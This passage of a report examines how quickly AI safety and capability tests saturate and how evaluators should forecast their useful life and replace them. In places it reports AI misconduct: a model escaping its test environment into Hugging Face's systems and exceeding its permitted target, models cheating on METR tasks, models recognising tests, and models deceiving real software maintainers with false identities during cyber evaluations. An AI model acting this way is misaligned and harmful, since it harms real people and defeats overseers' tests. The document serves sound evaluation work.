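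This is still an S-curve over time, with k equal to a × g, but testers don't have to wait for new records. They can run 20 existing models of varying strength on the day the test is ready and estimate the test's slope and difficulty from their scores.

The estimate of a test's difficulty is poor if nearly all existing models score close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most of the scores lie on the flat part of the curve. A forecast made soon after a hard test is released is therefore likely to overestimate how long the test will stay useful.

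### Spreading out the difficulty

The slope of a test depends largely on how much its tasks differ in difficulty. If every task has a difficulty of 150 on the ECI scale and a slope of 0.2, the best score climbs from 20% to 90% over 18 ECI points, or 1.3 years. If the tasks are instead spread evenly over difficulties of 130, 140, 150, 160 and 170, each still with a slope of 0.2, models solve the easy tasks sooner and the hard ones later, so the same climb takes 38 points, or 2.7 years. The test as a whole then has a slope of about 0.1 and stays useful about twice as long with the same number of tasks.

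A task measures a model most precisely when the model solves it about half the time, so it becomes less precise as the best models improve past that point. In item response theory, the task's information about a model is a²p(1 − p), where a is the task's slope and p is the model's chance of solving it. If a task has a slope of 0.2 and today's best model solves it half the time, the best model will solve it 94% of the time in a year and 99.6% in two years. The task's information about the best model will fall to 22% of today's value after one year and 1.5% after two. To measure the best model as precisely as before, testers would need nearly five times as many such tasks after a year and nearly 70 times as many after two.

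When the best model is at 150, a test with 100 tasks at that difficulty gives the most information 100 tasks can give, while the test with spread-out tasks gives only as much as 40 ideally placed ones. Once the best model reaches 170, the concentrated test gives as much information as about seven ideally placed tasks, and the spread-out test as much as about 30. The spread-out test is therefore better for following progress over several years, and the concentrated test is better for comparing two models now.

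In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) account for leaked answers as well as capability. In their model, a task's power to separate models is φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the task's difficulty, c is the capability of the best models, and φ is largest when θ = c. The factor z, between 0 and 1, measures how predictable the task has become through leaks or training against the test. Even when θ = c, a task with z = 0.5 has half the power it would have with z = 0. They don't estimate these quantities from data, but their model shows why a test can lose its value faster than a forecast based on capability alone would suggest.

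A more basic weakness of the single scale is that a model can be better at programming than its overall capability suggests, and worse at reading images. On SWE-bench Verified, the framework predicted scores that were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It explained 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40. A hacking test could therefore stop being useful earlier than forecast if one developer trains heavily on hacking, even if overall capability rises as predicted.

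High capability scores also don't guarantee success at less tidy work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Forecasting from task length

METR's time horizon measures an agent's capability by how long tasks take people. METR has skilled people attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed, or uses an expert's estimate when too few do. It then runs an agent on every task, usually six times, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time the task takes people. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. The horizon reflects the difficulty of the tasks rather than the agent's own working time,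 which is usually much shorter than a person's.

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a test's longest tasks is

months left = doubling time × log₂(longest task/current horizon)

If a test's longest tasks are 32 times the current horizon, the horizon must double five times to reach them. The test will last 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 35 months if it doubles every seven.

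At that point, agents complete half of the longest tasks, so a claim that no agent can do tasks that long fails much earlier. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, found that 80% horizons are about five times shorter than 50% horizons. If the fitted curve has the same shape for longer tasks, an agent completes 10% of tasks that are about 13 times as long as its 50% horizon. The rule-out in the example would then have only 1.3 doublings left, which is five months at the faster rate and nine at the slower one.

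The original study estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. With these tasks, the estimated doubling time was 196.5 days across all years, 130.8 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Five doublings take 32, 21 or 15 months at these rates, so choosing a later starting year can more than halve the forecast. The new tasks also shortened the estimate for models since 2023 from about 165 days to 131.

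METR's latest figures come from a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a test whose longest tasks take an expert 20 weeks would last between 15 and 16 months.

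### Measuring past the longest tasks

METR had to build longer tasks because agents had become too capable for the old ones. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The "longest task" in the formula should therefore mean the longest task length at which a test has enough tasks to give a steady result.

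Because there are so few long tasks, even the current horizon is hard to estimate precisely. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.6 doublings apart, so at four months per doubling, forecasts based on them differ by more than 14 months.

Cheating can add to the uncertainty. METR could not produce a reliable horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on its tasks. Metavert reports estimates of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The lowest and highest estimates are over 4.5 doublings apart, or more than 18 months of progress at the same rate.

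Errors in the human times affect the forecast less than they affect the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If people's recorded times are all too long by the same factor, the error also cancels out of the ratio between the longest task and the current horizon. It doesn't cancel if the error grows with task length, and METR relies more on guesses for its longest tasks.

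Multiplying task length by the same factor may also not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty for AI barely rises as tasks lengthen from two minutes to 30 minutes, then rises steadily again. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in time horizons in earlier years may have come from models passing through this easier range. Nobody knows whether there are similar ranges among tasks that take weeks.

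The method is least reliable when testers apply a horizon measured on one kind of work to another. METR's curve gives an agent with a 12-hour horizon about a 39% chance of completing a 20-hour task, but Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, a cyber range with an estimated human time of 20 hours. This may be partly because success rates differ greatly between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. For a test with one long task, the success rate predicted from the horizon is better read as the chance that the agent can do the task at all.

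Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from ECI scores with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The companies' figures come from different tasks and methods, so the exact ratios mean little, but a factor of 33 is about five doublings. A test built from messy office work could last a year or two longer than one built from tidy programming tasks of the same length.

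### How past forecasts turned out

Most published forecasts of agent scores are recent, and few of their target dates have arrived. The table shows four that we can at least partly check.

| Forecast | Made | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues on Cybench | February 2025 | 90% in December 2026 (95% interval: April 2026 to April 2029) | 100% on 35 of the 40 challenges by April 2026 |
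| Pimpale and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified | February 2025 | 90% in March 2026 (95% interval: October 2025 to September 2027) | OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value |
| *AI 2027* on SWE-bench Verified | April 2025 | 85% by the end of August 2025 | About 75% that month |
| Cotra on METR's time horizon | January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 (60% interval: 15 to 40) | About 12 hours in February, about a working week by November |

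The Cybench result came eight months before the central forecast, at the very start of the forecast interval. Even if Mythos Preview had failed all five challenges that Anthropic couldn't run, it would have scored 87.5%, just below the threshold, so the forecast was still clearly too slow. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too slow because they fitted their curves mainly to models from before the spread of reasoning models, which gain a lot from extra computing power during a task.

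Pimpale and colleagues forecast when agents would master SWE-bench Verified, and their date was close to the test's actual end. But OpenAI gave up on the test because of leaks into training data and faulty grading, neither of which could be predicted from a curve fitted to the scores.

The SWE-bench forecast also depended heavily on elicitation. The March 2026 date is based on the best public scaffolds. With Pimpale and colleagues' own simple scaffold, the central date was January 2028, nearly two years later. Anyone forecasting when a safety test will expire has to state what level of elicitation they assume. If the test is used to rule out a capability, they should assume the best elicitation an attacker could plausibly manage.

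They also predicted when agents would match the experts' baseline on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. Their central estimate was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That range of nearly eight years reflects the lack of data, but it is too wide to use for scheduling a replacement test.

Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by the end of August 2025. A commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the score was about 64% when the scenario came out and had reached only 75% after the release of GPT-5. It had risen about half as much as predicted.

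In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her January forecast much too conservative after seven weeks, when Opus 4.6 had more than doubled the best time horizon. The forecast may look less wrong against the end-of-year result, since the top of her 60% interval was about 40 hours, or one working week. However, METR had changed its tasks by then, and stronger models may have longer horizons.

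Ho and colleagues' trend did well over the same period. Starting from GPT-5's capability score and assuming growth of 0.55 units a year, their formula for converting capability into a time horizon gives 40 hours in about November 2026, which is when METR reported a horizon of that length. Some of this accuracy is luck, since the same formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of three hours, while METR measured two hours and 17 minutes.

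METR's own test suite provides another check. When METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in late January 2026, the best model had a horizon of about five hours, 1.7 doublings short of the 16-hour limit. At METR's three doubling times, reliable measurement would have ended in late June, early September or late December. METR issued its warning on 8 May, 99 days after the release and about seven weeks before the earliest of those dates.

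The AI Security Institute was also surprised by how soon models solved Zero Energy, even after raising its cyber forecasts several times in 2026. If forecasters' errors were random, they would lower their estimates about as often as they raised them. Several upward revisions in a row suggest that a method is reacting too slowly to progress, and that the next forecast should allow for progress to be faster than expected again.

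### Changes that a trend cannot include

Extending a trend in old scores means assuming that progress will continue at a similar rate, and that assumption may already be wrong. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). If progress sped up this much across the industry, a test with 2.6 years left at the old rate would last 1.3 years, with a range of ten months to two years. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

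Agents also improve with each model release, and one release can saturate several tests at once. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average rate of progress would have been a poor guide to how much this release would shorten each test's useful life.

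A new interface or a newly discovered flaw can end a test even if agents keep improving at the predicted rate. Testers can't use agents' scores in a simulated mailbox to predict when a developer will give them a browser. A flaw in the grader may go unnoticed for a year, and its discovery can then invalidate every score within a day. Testers can allow for such events by looking at how often similar tests have ended this way, for example with the survival methods described earlier, but they can't predict the dates from the trend in scores.

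### Ranges and model generations

Given this record, it's better to calculate the end date with several plausible growth rates, ceilings and levels of elicitation, and report the range, than to plan around a single date. With 32-fold room and METR's three doubling times from January, the range is 15 to 32 months. Someone who relies on the test to rule out a dangerous capability should plan for the early end of the range or slightly before it, because leaving that capability unmeasured is worse than spending some money on a replacement too soon.

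Published forecast intervals usually extend further after the central date than before it. Pimpale and colleagues' interval for Cybench began eight months before the central date and ended 28 months after it. Testers shouldn't wait just because a test may expire late, since missing an early date does more harm.

Counting a test's remaining life in model generations also helps, because a test normally expires when a new model comes out. If a developer releases a stronger model every four months and capabilities grow by 14 ECI points a year, each release adds 4.7 points on average. A test with 36 points left should then last through seven releases, and one with 18 points left through three.

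Averages hide large jumps, so testers should also compare a test's remaining room with the biggest recent jump. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, but the horizon grew from about five hours to 12, or 1.3 doublings. METR's suite then had 0.4 doublings left before its 16-hour limit. At a four-month doubling time, the formula gives less than two months, but that figure depends on a very uncertain horizon. Counting in model generations is more dependable. Another jump of 1.3 doublings would exceed the limit, so METR could expect to need new tasks for the next major model, which was Mythos Preview.

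### Why propensity scores are hard to extrapolate

A harm score is the product of a model's attempt rate and its completion rate, which can move in opposite directions. In the earlier example, the score rose from 8% to 24% from one model to the next. A straight line through those two scores predicts 40% for a third model. But if safety training cuts the third model's attempt rate to 5%, its score will be about 5%, even if it completes 95% of its attempts.

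The attempt rate can change completely within one release because it depends on what the developer decides to train. After GPT-5.6 Sol broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built a test of whether models facing a difficult or impossible task go beyond the target they have permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Nobody could have predicted that drop from earlier scores, and the new score can't be extrapolated because it is already the lowest possible.

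Attackers change their methods in response to defences, so attack success rates can rise again even if the model stays the same. How often models recognise that they are being tested also changes between generations, and nobody can yet predict how this recognition will affect their behaviour.

Testers can use the methods above to forecast only one part of a harm score, the completion rate. They can estimate it by giving agents harmless tasks with the same steps as the harmful ones, as AgentHarm does. If agents complete 20% of those tasks today and the test has a slope of 0.1, they should complete 90% in about 2.6 years. After that, testers can't attribute a low harm score to incompetence, but the forecast doesn't cover how many of the harmful tasks agents will attempt.

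## Designing and replacing tests

Building a replacement for an expiring test takes months, and agents keep improving in the meantime. Testers therefore have to decide how many tests to build at the same time and how much harder each should be than the current one.

### How many tests to build at once

Suppose a test takes B months to build and stays useful for L months. To avoid a gap, testers have to finish a new test every L months, so the average number of builds in progress must be at least

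B/L

The AI Security Institute took five months to build Zero Energy. If tests like that stay useful for four months, the ratio of build time to useful life is 1.25, so one team can't keep up and the institute needs two builds under way at once. If they stay useful for 12 months, the ratio is 0.42 and one team is enough, as long as it starts each build within seven months of releasing the last test.

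Some tests expire before they are useful, as Zero Energy did as a rule-out test. If a share f of builds end that way, the ratio of build time (B) to useful life (L) becomes B/(L × (1 − f)). For example, if builds take five months, tests last four months, and half the builds are lost, the ratio is 2.5, so testers need three teams.

The ratio applies to each kind of risk separately. A company that needs current tests for hacking, biological weapons, influence campaigns and AI research would be building five such tests at a time on average. One new model can also make several tests obsolete at once, so a finished test in reserve is worth having, although it loses some of its useful life before it is used.

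### How far ahead to aim

A test that takes five months to build and then has to last 12 months must suit the agents of 17 months from now. If the recent trend of 14 ECI points a year continues, the best models will by then be about 20 points stronger than today's. If progress is twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, they will be about 40 points stronger.

The same calculation works for task length. Recent agents can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Seventeen months is 4.7 doublings, or a 26-fold increase, so agents would then complete about half of the tasks that take a person half a year. To keep their success rate below 10%, the tasks would have to be about 13 times longer than that, which is more than six years of one person's work. Nobody can build and check many tasks that long. Making tasks longer is therefore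 probably not enough to rule out a capability for a whole year, and testers should plan to use each test for less time and replace tests more often.

Making a test too hard is also a mistake, because if every agent scores zero, the results can't show whether agents are getting closer to a dangerous capability. Including tasks with a wide range of difficulty protects against making the test too easy or too hard, but it makes the test less precise at any one time.

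A pilot can show early that a test misses its intended difficulty. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, recommends publishing a few of the hardest tasks first and seeing how agents do on them while building the rest. Testers can start even earlier by manually running a coding agent on one task. If the best agent solves three of ten pilot tasks, its success rate on such tasks is almost certainly above 5%, and the builders can change the design after a few weeks instead of five months.

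### Starting close to zero

El Filali and Bedar recommend designing a new benchmark so that the best models score between 0.1% and 10%. They also cite a stricter rule from SWE-bench co-creator Ofir Press, who suggests tasks so hard that models would still score zero if they became three times better.

On the S-curve from the previous section, with a slope of 0.2 and growth of 14 ECI points a year, the best score takes about 11 months to climb from 40% to 90%, 19 months from 10%, and 39 months from 0.1%. Cutting the starting score from 10% to 0.1% therefore only doubles the test's life, and it makes the early results nearly worthless. On a test with 100 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance of solving none of them, and it would get the same score if all the tasks were broken.

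Past results modestly support the rule. The best score on the Remote Labor Index started at 2.5% and had reached only 41.3% after 13 months. But GPT-5.6 Sol always failed Zero Energy, so that test met even Press's rule, and the next models solved it immediately. A starting score near zero protects a test with many separate tasks better than a test with one long task, because a small gain in reliability can be enough for an agent to complete the long task.

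Press also asks whether a system that solved the benchmark would make someone more productive, which excludes puzzles that are hard but pointless. For a dangerous-capability test, we can ask whether a system that solved it would help an attacker. If it wouldn't, the test may stay unsolved for years and still be a poor measure of danger.

### What a harder test has to give up

Epoch AI argues that a new benchmark can stay hard if its makers give up at least one of the usual features: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and tasks on which experts still beat AI. This takes more time and money.

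Giving up text-only tasks is the easiest of the four. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models which step of the manual first used each part. In May 2026, the best models got about 40% right. Tests like this are quick to make, but they are useful for safety only where the harm depends on seeing, for instance when an agent has to operate a control panel by looking at its screen.

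Longer tasks have a mixed record. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and METR developed, gives an agent a program's documentation and a working copy of the program, but not its source code. The agent has to write a new program that behaves identically. The originals range from a few lines of code to very large projects, so the developers can make the test harder without redesigning it, and can build the next version faster. But agents had mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. The largest program they could definitely reproduce had about 16,000 lines. Tom Adamczewski, the engineer who led the work, guessed that reproducing it would take an unassisted person several weeks.

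MirrorCode's tasks suit agents unusually well because an agent can compare its program with the original as often as it likes and always knows how much progress it has made. An attacker inside a company's network gets much less feedback. A long attack could therefore stay hard for agents after they have mastered an equally long programming task, so testers shouldn't use results on one kind of task to decide when to replace tests of the other.

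Tests that don't have to be easy to grade can include work that only people can judge well. Epoch AI suggests using existing contests and review processes. For example, judges at the International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions in 2025 by the same rules as the students' solutions. A safety team could ask the professionals who assess human penetration testers (people companies pay to attack their systems) to assess an agent's report. These graders are harder to fool with a shortcut, but grading each new model this way takes more time and money.

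The fourth option is to set problems that no person has solved. Epoch AI has done this with *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which contains unsolved mathematical questions whose answers a program can check. No solution exists to leak, and each success is a new mathematical result. However, such a test has few problems, and nobody knows which ones agents are close to solving, so its score may stay at zero and then jump. Scores rise more gradually on problems with no best possible answer, such as making a program run faster.

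Unsolved problems are riskier in security, where the nearest equivalent is finding unknown flaws in software that people use, because a successful test produces a usable weapon. Letting models reach the real world during a test is also dangerous. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute gave two models internet access during cyber evaluations. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They created false GitHub identities and sent deceptive emails to maintainers of real software. The institute is now building new network controls and live monitoring, which will presumably make its next tests take longer to build.

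### Fresh tasks and live attackers

Replacing tasks regularly keeps answers from leaking into training data. Akhtar and colleagues recommend it, along with rotating hidden subsets of tasks. But they recorded each benchmark's properties only once, so their data can't show whether refreshed tests last longer. LiveBench, which is updated regularly, was among the most saturated benchmarks on their index. New tasks of the same difficulty stop memorised answers from helping, but agents that have learned the skill can still solve them.

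Generated tasks have the same limit. A script can produce a thousand versions of one network attack by changing the machine names and passwords, but an agent that has learned the attack will solve them all. In the sample of 60 benchmarks, the 14 built from templates did not differ significantly in saturation from the other 46. Fully synthetic benchmarks had low saturation, but they were also recent.

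There is somewhat better evidence that careful work by experts keeps a benchmark useful for longer. Specialists tested one another's questions for GPQA, and it outlasted several mathematics tests that the first reasoning models mastered at once. Akhtar and colleagues also cite ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, as an expert-made benchmark that remained unsaturated despite long use. OpenAI has since announced a score of 99.9% on the third version of ARC-AGI, so good design seems to delay saturation rather than prevent it.

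For propensity tests, human attackers are the best source of new tasks, because they drop methods that fail and develop those that work. Organisers can make contests like Gray Swan's easier to compare over time by entering the same older model in every round. If attackers' success rate against that model doubles from one contest to the next, the attackers have probably improved, and a newer model whose rate stayed the same has become more resistant.

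### Measuring more than accuracy

When the best agents all succeed, testers can still compare how much they cost, how long they take and how consistently they succeed, as researchers did with CORE-Bench.

These measures keep a test useful for longer when choosing between agents. They can't make the test able to rule out a capability again, since an agent that breaks into a network at great expense can still break in. Cost may matter to a narrower claim, such as that an attack is too expensive for most criminals, but that claim can quickly stop being true. The newer of the two models that solved Zero Energy did so for less than half the older one's median cost.

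Reliability takes many runs to measure. If an agent succeeds in all of 100 runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 3%. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand runs, testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure. That is affordable for a mailbox test that takes a minute, but 3,000 runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run would cost about $500,000.

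### Deciding when to replace a test

A plan for renewing a test starts with the claim the test supports, because that claim determines when the test stops being useful. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to write rules for revising, expanding or retiring a benchmark when they design it, and to apply them once the benchmark can no longer distinguish the best models. That timing suits a test that only ranks models, but it is far too late for one used to rule out a capability, because the claim fails as soon as one agent succeeds.

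For a ranking test, the planner can calculate a warning score from the retirement score:

ln(s_w/(1 − s_w)) = ln(s_r/(1 − s_r)) − a × g × T

Here s_r is the score at which testers retire the test, s_w is the warning score at which they must begin work on its replacement, a is the test's slope, g is the yearly growth in capability, and T is the build time plus a safety margin, in years. With retirement at 90%, a slope of 0.2, growth of 14 points a year and a five-month build, the warning score is 74%. A four-month margin, roughly the time between model releases, lowers it to 52%. Testers should therefore begin the next test when the best agent passes about half of the current one, while the current one still seems useful.

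If evaluators rule out a capability because agents can't finish one long task, they need a warning before an agent finishes it, such as the number of steps completed. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview completed all 32 only about two months after Opus 4.6 came out, so a warning at half the steps would have come too late for a replacement test that takes five months to build. It is safer to start building the replacement as soon as such a test goes into use.

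Scores are a poor basis for deciding when to replace a propensity test, because a low score can mean that the agent is safe or that the test is useless. Testers can check a test by rerunning it on an older model known to misbehave. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted target in 48% of runs of OpenAI's test. If the same model almost never did so in a new version, the revision would have broken something. This check can't rule out that newer models recognise the test, so testers still need evidence from outside it.

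Other triggers are events, and testers can list them in advance along with the first thing to do.

| Event | What may have expired | First check |
|---|---|---|
| A new model generation | Rule-outs and rankings | Run the hardest tasks with the best available elicitation |
| A new tool, interface or kind of memory | The claim that the test covers normal use | Try a small set of attacks through the new route |
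| A leaked answer or a flaw in the grader | Every score the flaw could have changed | Search old transcripts for it and rescore them |
| A better scaffold or a much larger budget | Rule-outs for models already released | Retest those models |
| An incident in real use | The claim that the test would catch such behaviour | Recreate the incident and see whether the test detects it |

Most of these checks take days, and many will find that the test is still sound. They are useful mainly because they require someone to re-examine the test. Otherwise, an old score can remain in a safety argument because nobody had a reason to question it.

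A test needs a new version number whenever its tasks, grader or allowed budget change, and every published score should include that number. Otherwise readers will compare scores that aren't comparable, as could easily happen with Cybench after Anthropic corrected its grader.

### Linking old scores to new ones

Version numbers stop people from wrongly comparing scores from different versions of a test as if the versions were the same. A valid comparison between the old and new versions requires that they share some tasks, called anchor tasks.

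Suppose a company tests model A with 500 injection attacks, and 30% succeed. It then updates the test, and only 15% of the attacks succeed against model B. Without anchors, the company would probably announce that it had halved the risk. But suppose that 200 attacks appear in both versions:

| Successful attacks | Model A, old version | Model B, new version |
|---|---|---|
| 200 shared attacks | 60 (30%) | 58 (29%) |
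| 300 attacks found in one version only | 90 (30%) | 17 (6%) |
| All 500 attacks | 150 (30%) | 75 (15%) |

B did no better than A on the shared attacks. The overall rate fell because the new attacks were weaker. The difference on the shared attacks is one percentage point, with a margin of error of about nine points, so a real improvement of 15 points is very unlikely. With only 30 shared attacks, the margin would have been about 23 points, which is too wide to rule out an improvement of that size.

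Item response theory can extend the comparison to the whole test. Testers estimate the difficulty of every task separately in each version, then compare the two estimates for the anchors. If both scales use units of the same size, and the anchors average 140 on the old scale and 128 on the new one, adding 12 to every number on the new scale aligns the scales. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), show how a related family of statistical models can estimate the difficulty of individual test items. Difficulty estimates also help testers find bad anchors. If one anchor has become much easier while the rest have kept their relative difficulty, its answer has probably leaked.

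The main weakness of anchors, the tasks shared by the old and new versions of a test, is that they can leak, because they have been in use longest. If developers have trained against them, new models will look better than they are. Testers can reduce the problem by keeping anchors private and choosing tasks that only some current models pass, since a task that every model passes can't link scores on the two versions. They can also run the old models on the new version, if developers haven't yet withdrawn them, which gives a second link that doesn't depend on old tasks.

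### Which old tests to keep

Old tests are worth keeping for regression checks and for testing models behind the frontier, unless leaked answers or faulty grading have spoiled them. These models are becoming more dangerous too, as the CyberScoop headline *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) indicates. If open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by six months, a test that stopped ruling out a capability in frontier models in April may still rule it out in open-weight models until about October.

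An old test is more informative than a new one for open-weight models because testers can compare the results with scores from earlier frontier models. If an open-weight model completes 16 steps of The Last Ones, testers know that it performs about as well as Opus 4.6 did, and they have months of experience with what people could do with Opus 4.6. They have to use strong elicitation because users can retrain an open-weight model, strip out its safeguards and build any scaffold they like. They also have to run the test before release, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

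### How institutions renew their tests

Laws tend to require evaluation without naming tests. El Filali and Bedar cite the European Union's AI Act, under which some providers of general-purpose models must evaluate their models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. This wording doesn't go out of date as a list of benchmarks would, but it lets providers decide whether a test is still current, and they have an interest in keeping tests that their models pass.

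In January 2026, NIST published voluntary draft guidance for people who run automated benchmarks on language models and agents. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every aim of an evaluation. Researchers argued for attention to agents' reliability in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

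Guidance on building and replacing agent tests is harder to find. Singapore AISI's July 2026 *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* excludes agent evaluations, adversarial testing and how evaluators should build their own tests. It refers readers who test agents to other documents, including NIST's.

NIST has also started a standing programme, AITE, in which it tests submitted models on data that developers can't see in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. NIST plans to keep accepting new tests in the programme's final phase. AITE begins with models that interpret images rather than with agents. Still, a permanent programme has an advantage over a single benchmark, because its staff can replace a test without having to persuade a new set of users to adopt it.

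The US government has explicitly required tests to be renewed in one area, cyber capabilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, gave officials 60 days to "develop and maintain" a classified process for testing these capabilities in AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

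The White House met the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House kept the benchmarks and thresholds classified, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the framework for working with developers. The companies at a White House meeting on 4 August accepted that framework, but according to Nolan's source it didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk" and appeared to leave out open-weight models. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

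Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that publishing detailed tests of hacking skill could help attackers improve their own systems. Keeping the tests secret reduces that risk and keeps the answers out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests are still useful. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. They could confirm that a test still separates strong models from weak ones without publishing any of its tasks.

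The timetable also leaves testers little time to build new tests. Sixty days is less than half the time the AI Security Institute spent on Zero Energy, so the first version of the process probably relied on existing tests. A 30-day review leaves no time to build a new test if a model passes all the old ones, so the replacement has to be ready before the model arrives.

Companies' most important thresholds, such as OpenAI's Critical rating and Anthropic's threshold for AI research, describe capabilities rather than test scores. This let Anthropic drop Cybench and its automated research tasks without rewriting the thresholds. It also lets each company decide which evidence is good enough, and change that evidence when a test becomes inconvenient. It is easier to hold a company to a fixed test, but only while the test remains useful. A reasonable compromise would be for companies to name the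 current test for each threshold and the conditions under which they will replace it.

Outside auditors could check whether companies keep to such conditions. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026 and to form internal teams that monitor model safety, according to The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026). The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

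### Faster building or more monitoring

Burnham and Adamczewski, who build benchmarks at Epoch AI, think testers can keep up. Burnham points out that AI ability has jumped suddenly before, with GPT-4 and again with the first reasoning models, and that people responded each time by making harder benchmarks. Adamczewski expects funding to grow with the need for tests, because knowing what AI can do becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful. If every other benchmark were saturated, the one team with a working test would be in great demand. Burnham suggests judging the cost of benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue, and by that standard even a budget of millions of dollars is small.

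They also see ways to build faster. Many people can write tasks at the same time, and Adamczewski estimates that AI already doubles the speed of the work, though he calls this a guess and notes that people are bad at judging such speed-ups. Some of the work can't be divided. If two months of a five-month build must happen in sequence, tripling the staff cuts the other three months to one, so the build takes three months in total. If a test stays useful for four months, one build at a time would then be enough.

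The speed-up from AI helps less than it appears, because the number of builds testers need under way depends on B/L, the ratio of the time it takes to build a test to the time it takes agents to master it. If AI halves both times, that number stays the same. Finding good tasks may become the bottleneck. Burnham and Adamczewski both say AI systems have been poor at proposing tasks worth using, although newer models have done better.

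This optimism seems justified for rankings, because there will be work that agents can't do for some time yet, and a test only has to include some of it. But a test meant to rule out a particular harm has to be about that harm. Once agents can carry it out, a harder test would only show that they can't do something else. Building tests faster can't restore the rule-out, so developers then have to rely on safeguards, restricted access and evidence about how the model behaves in use.

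The best argument for putting more weight on monitoring is that records of real use include tools and requests that test designers didn't foresee, and they remain useful when a new model comes out. Incidents can also reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to test. The AI Security Institute was measuring the hacking skill of two models when they began to deceive real software maintainers, and its researchers still don't fully understand why.

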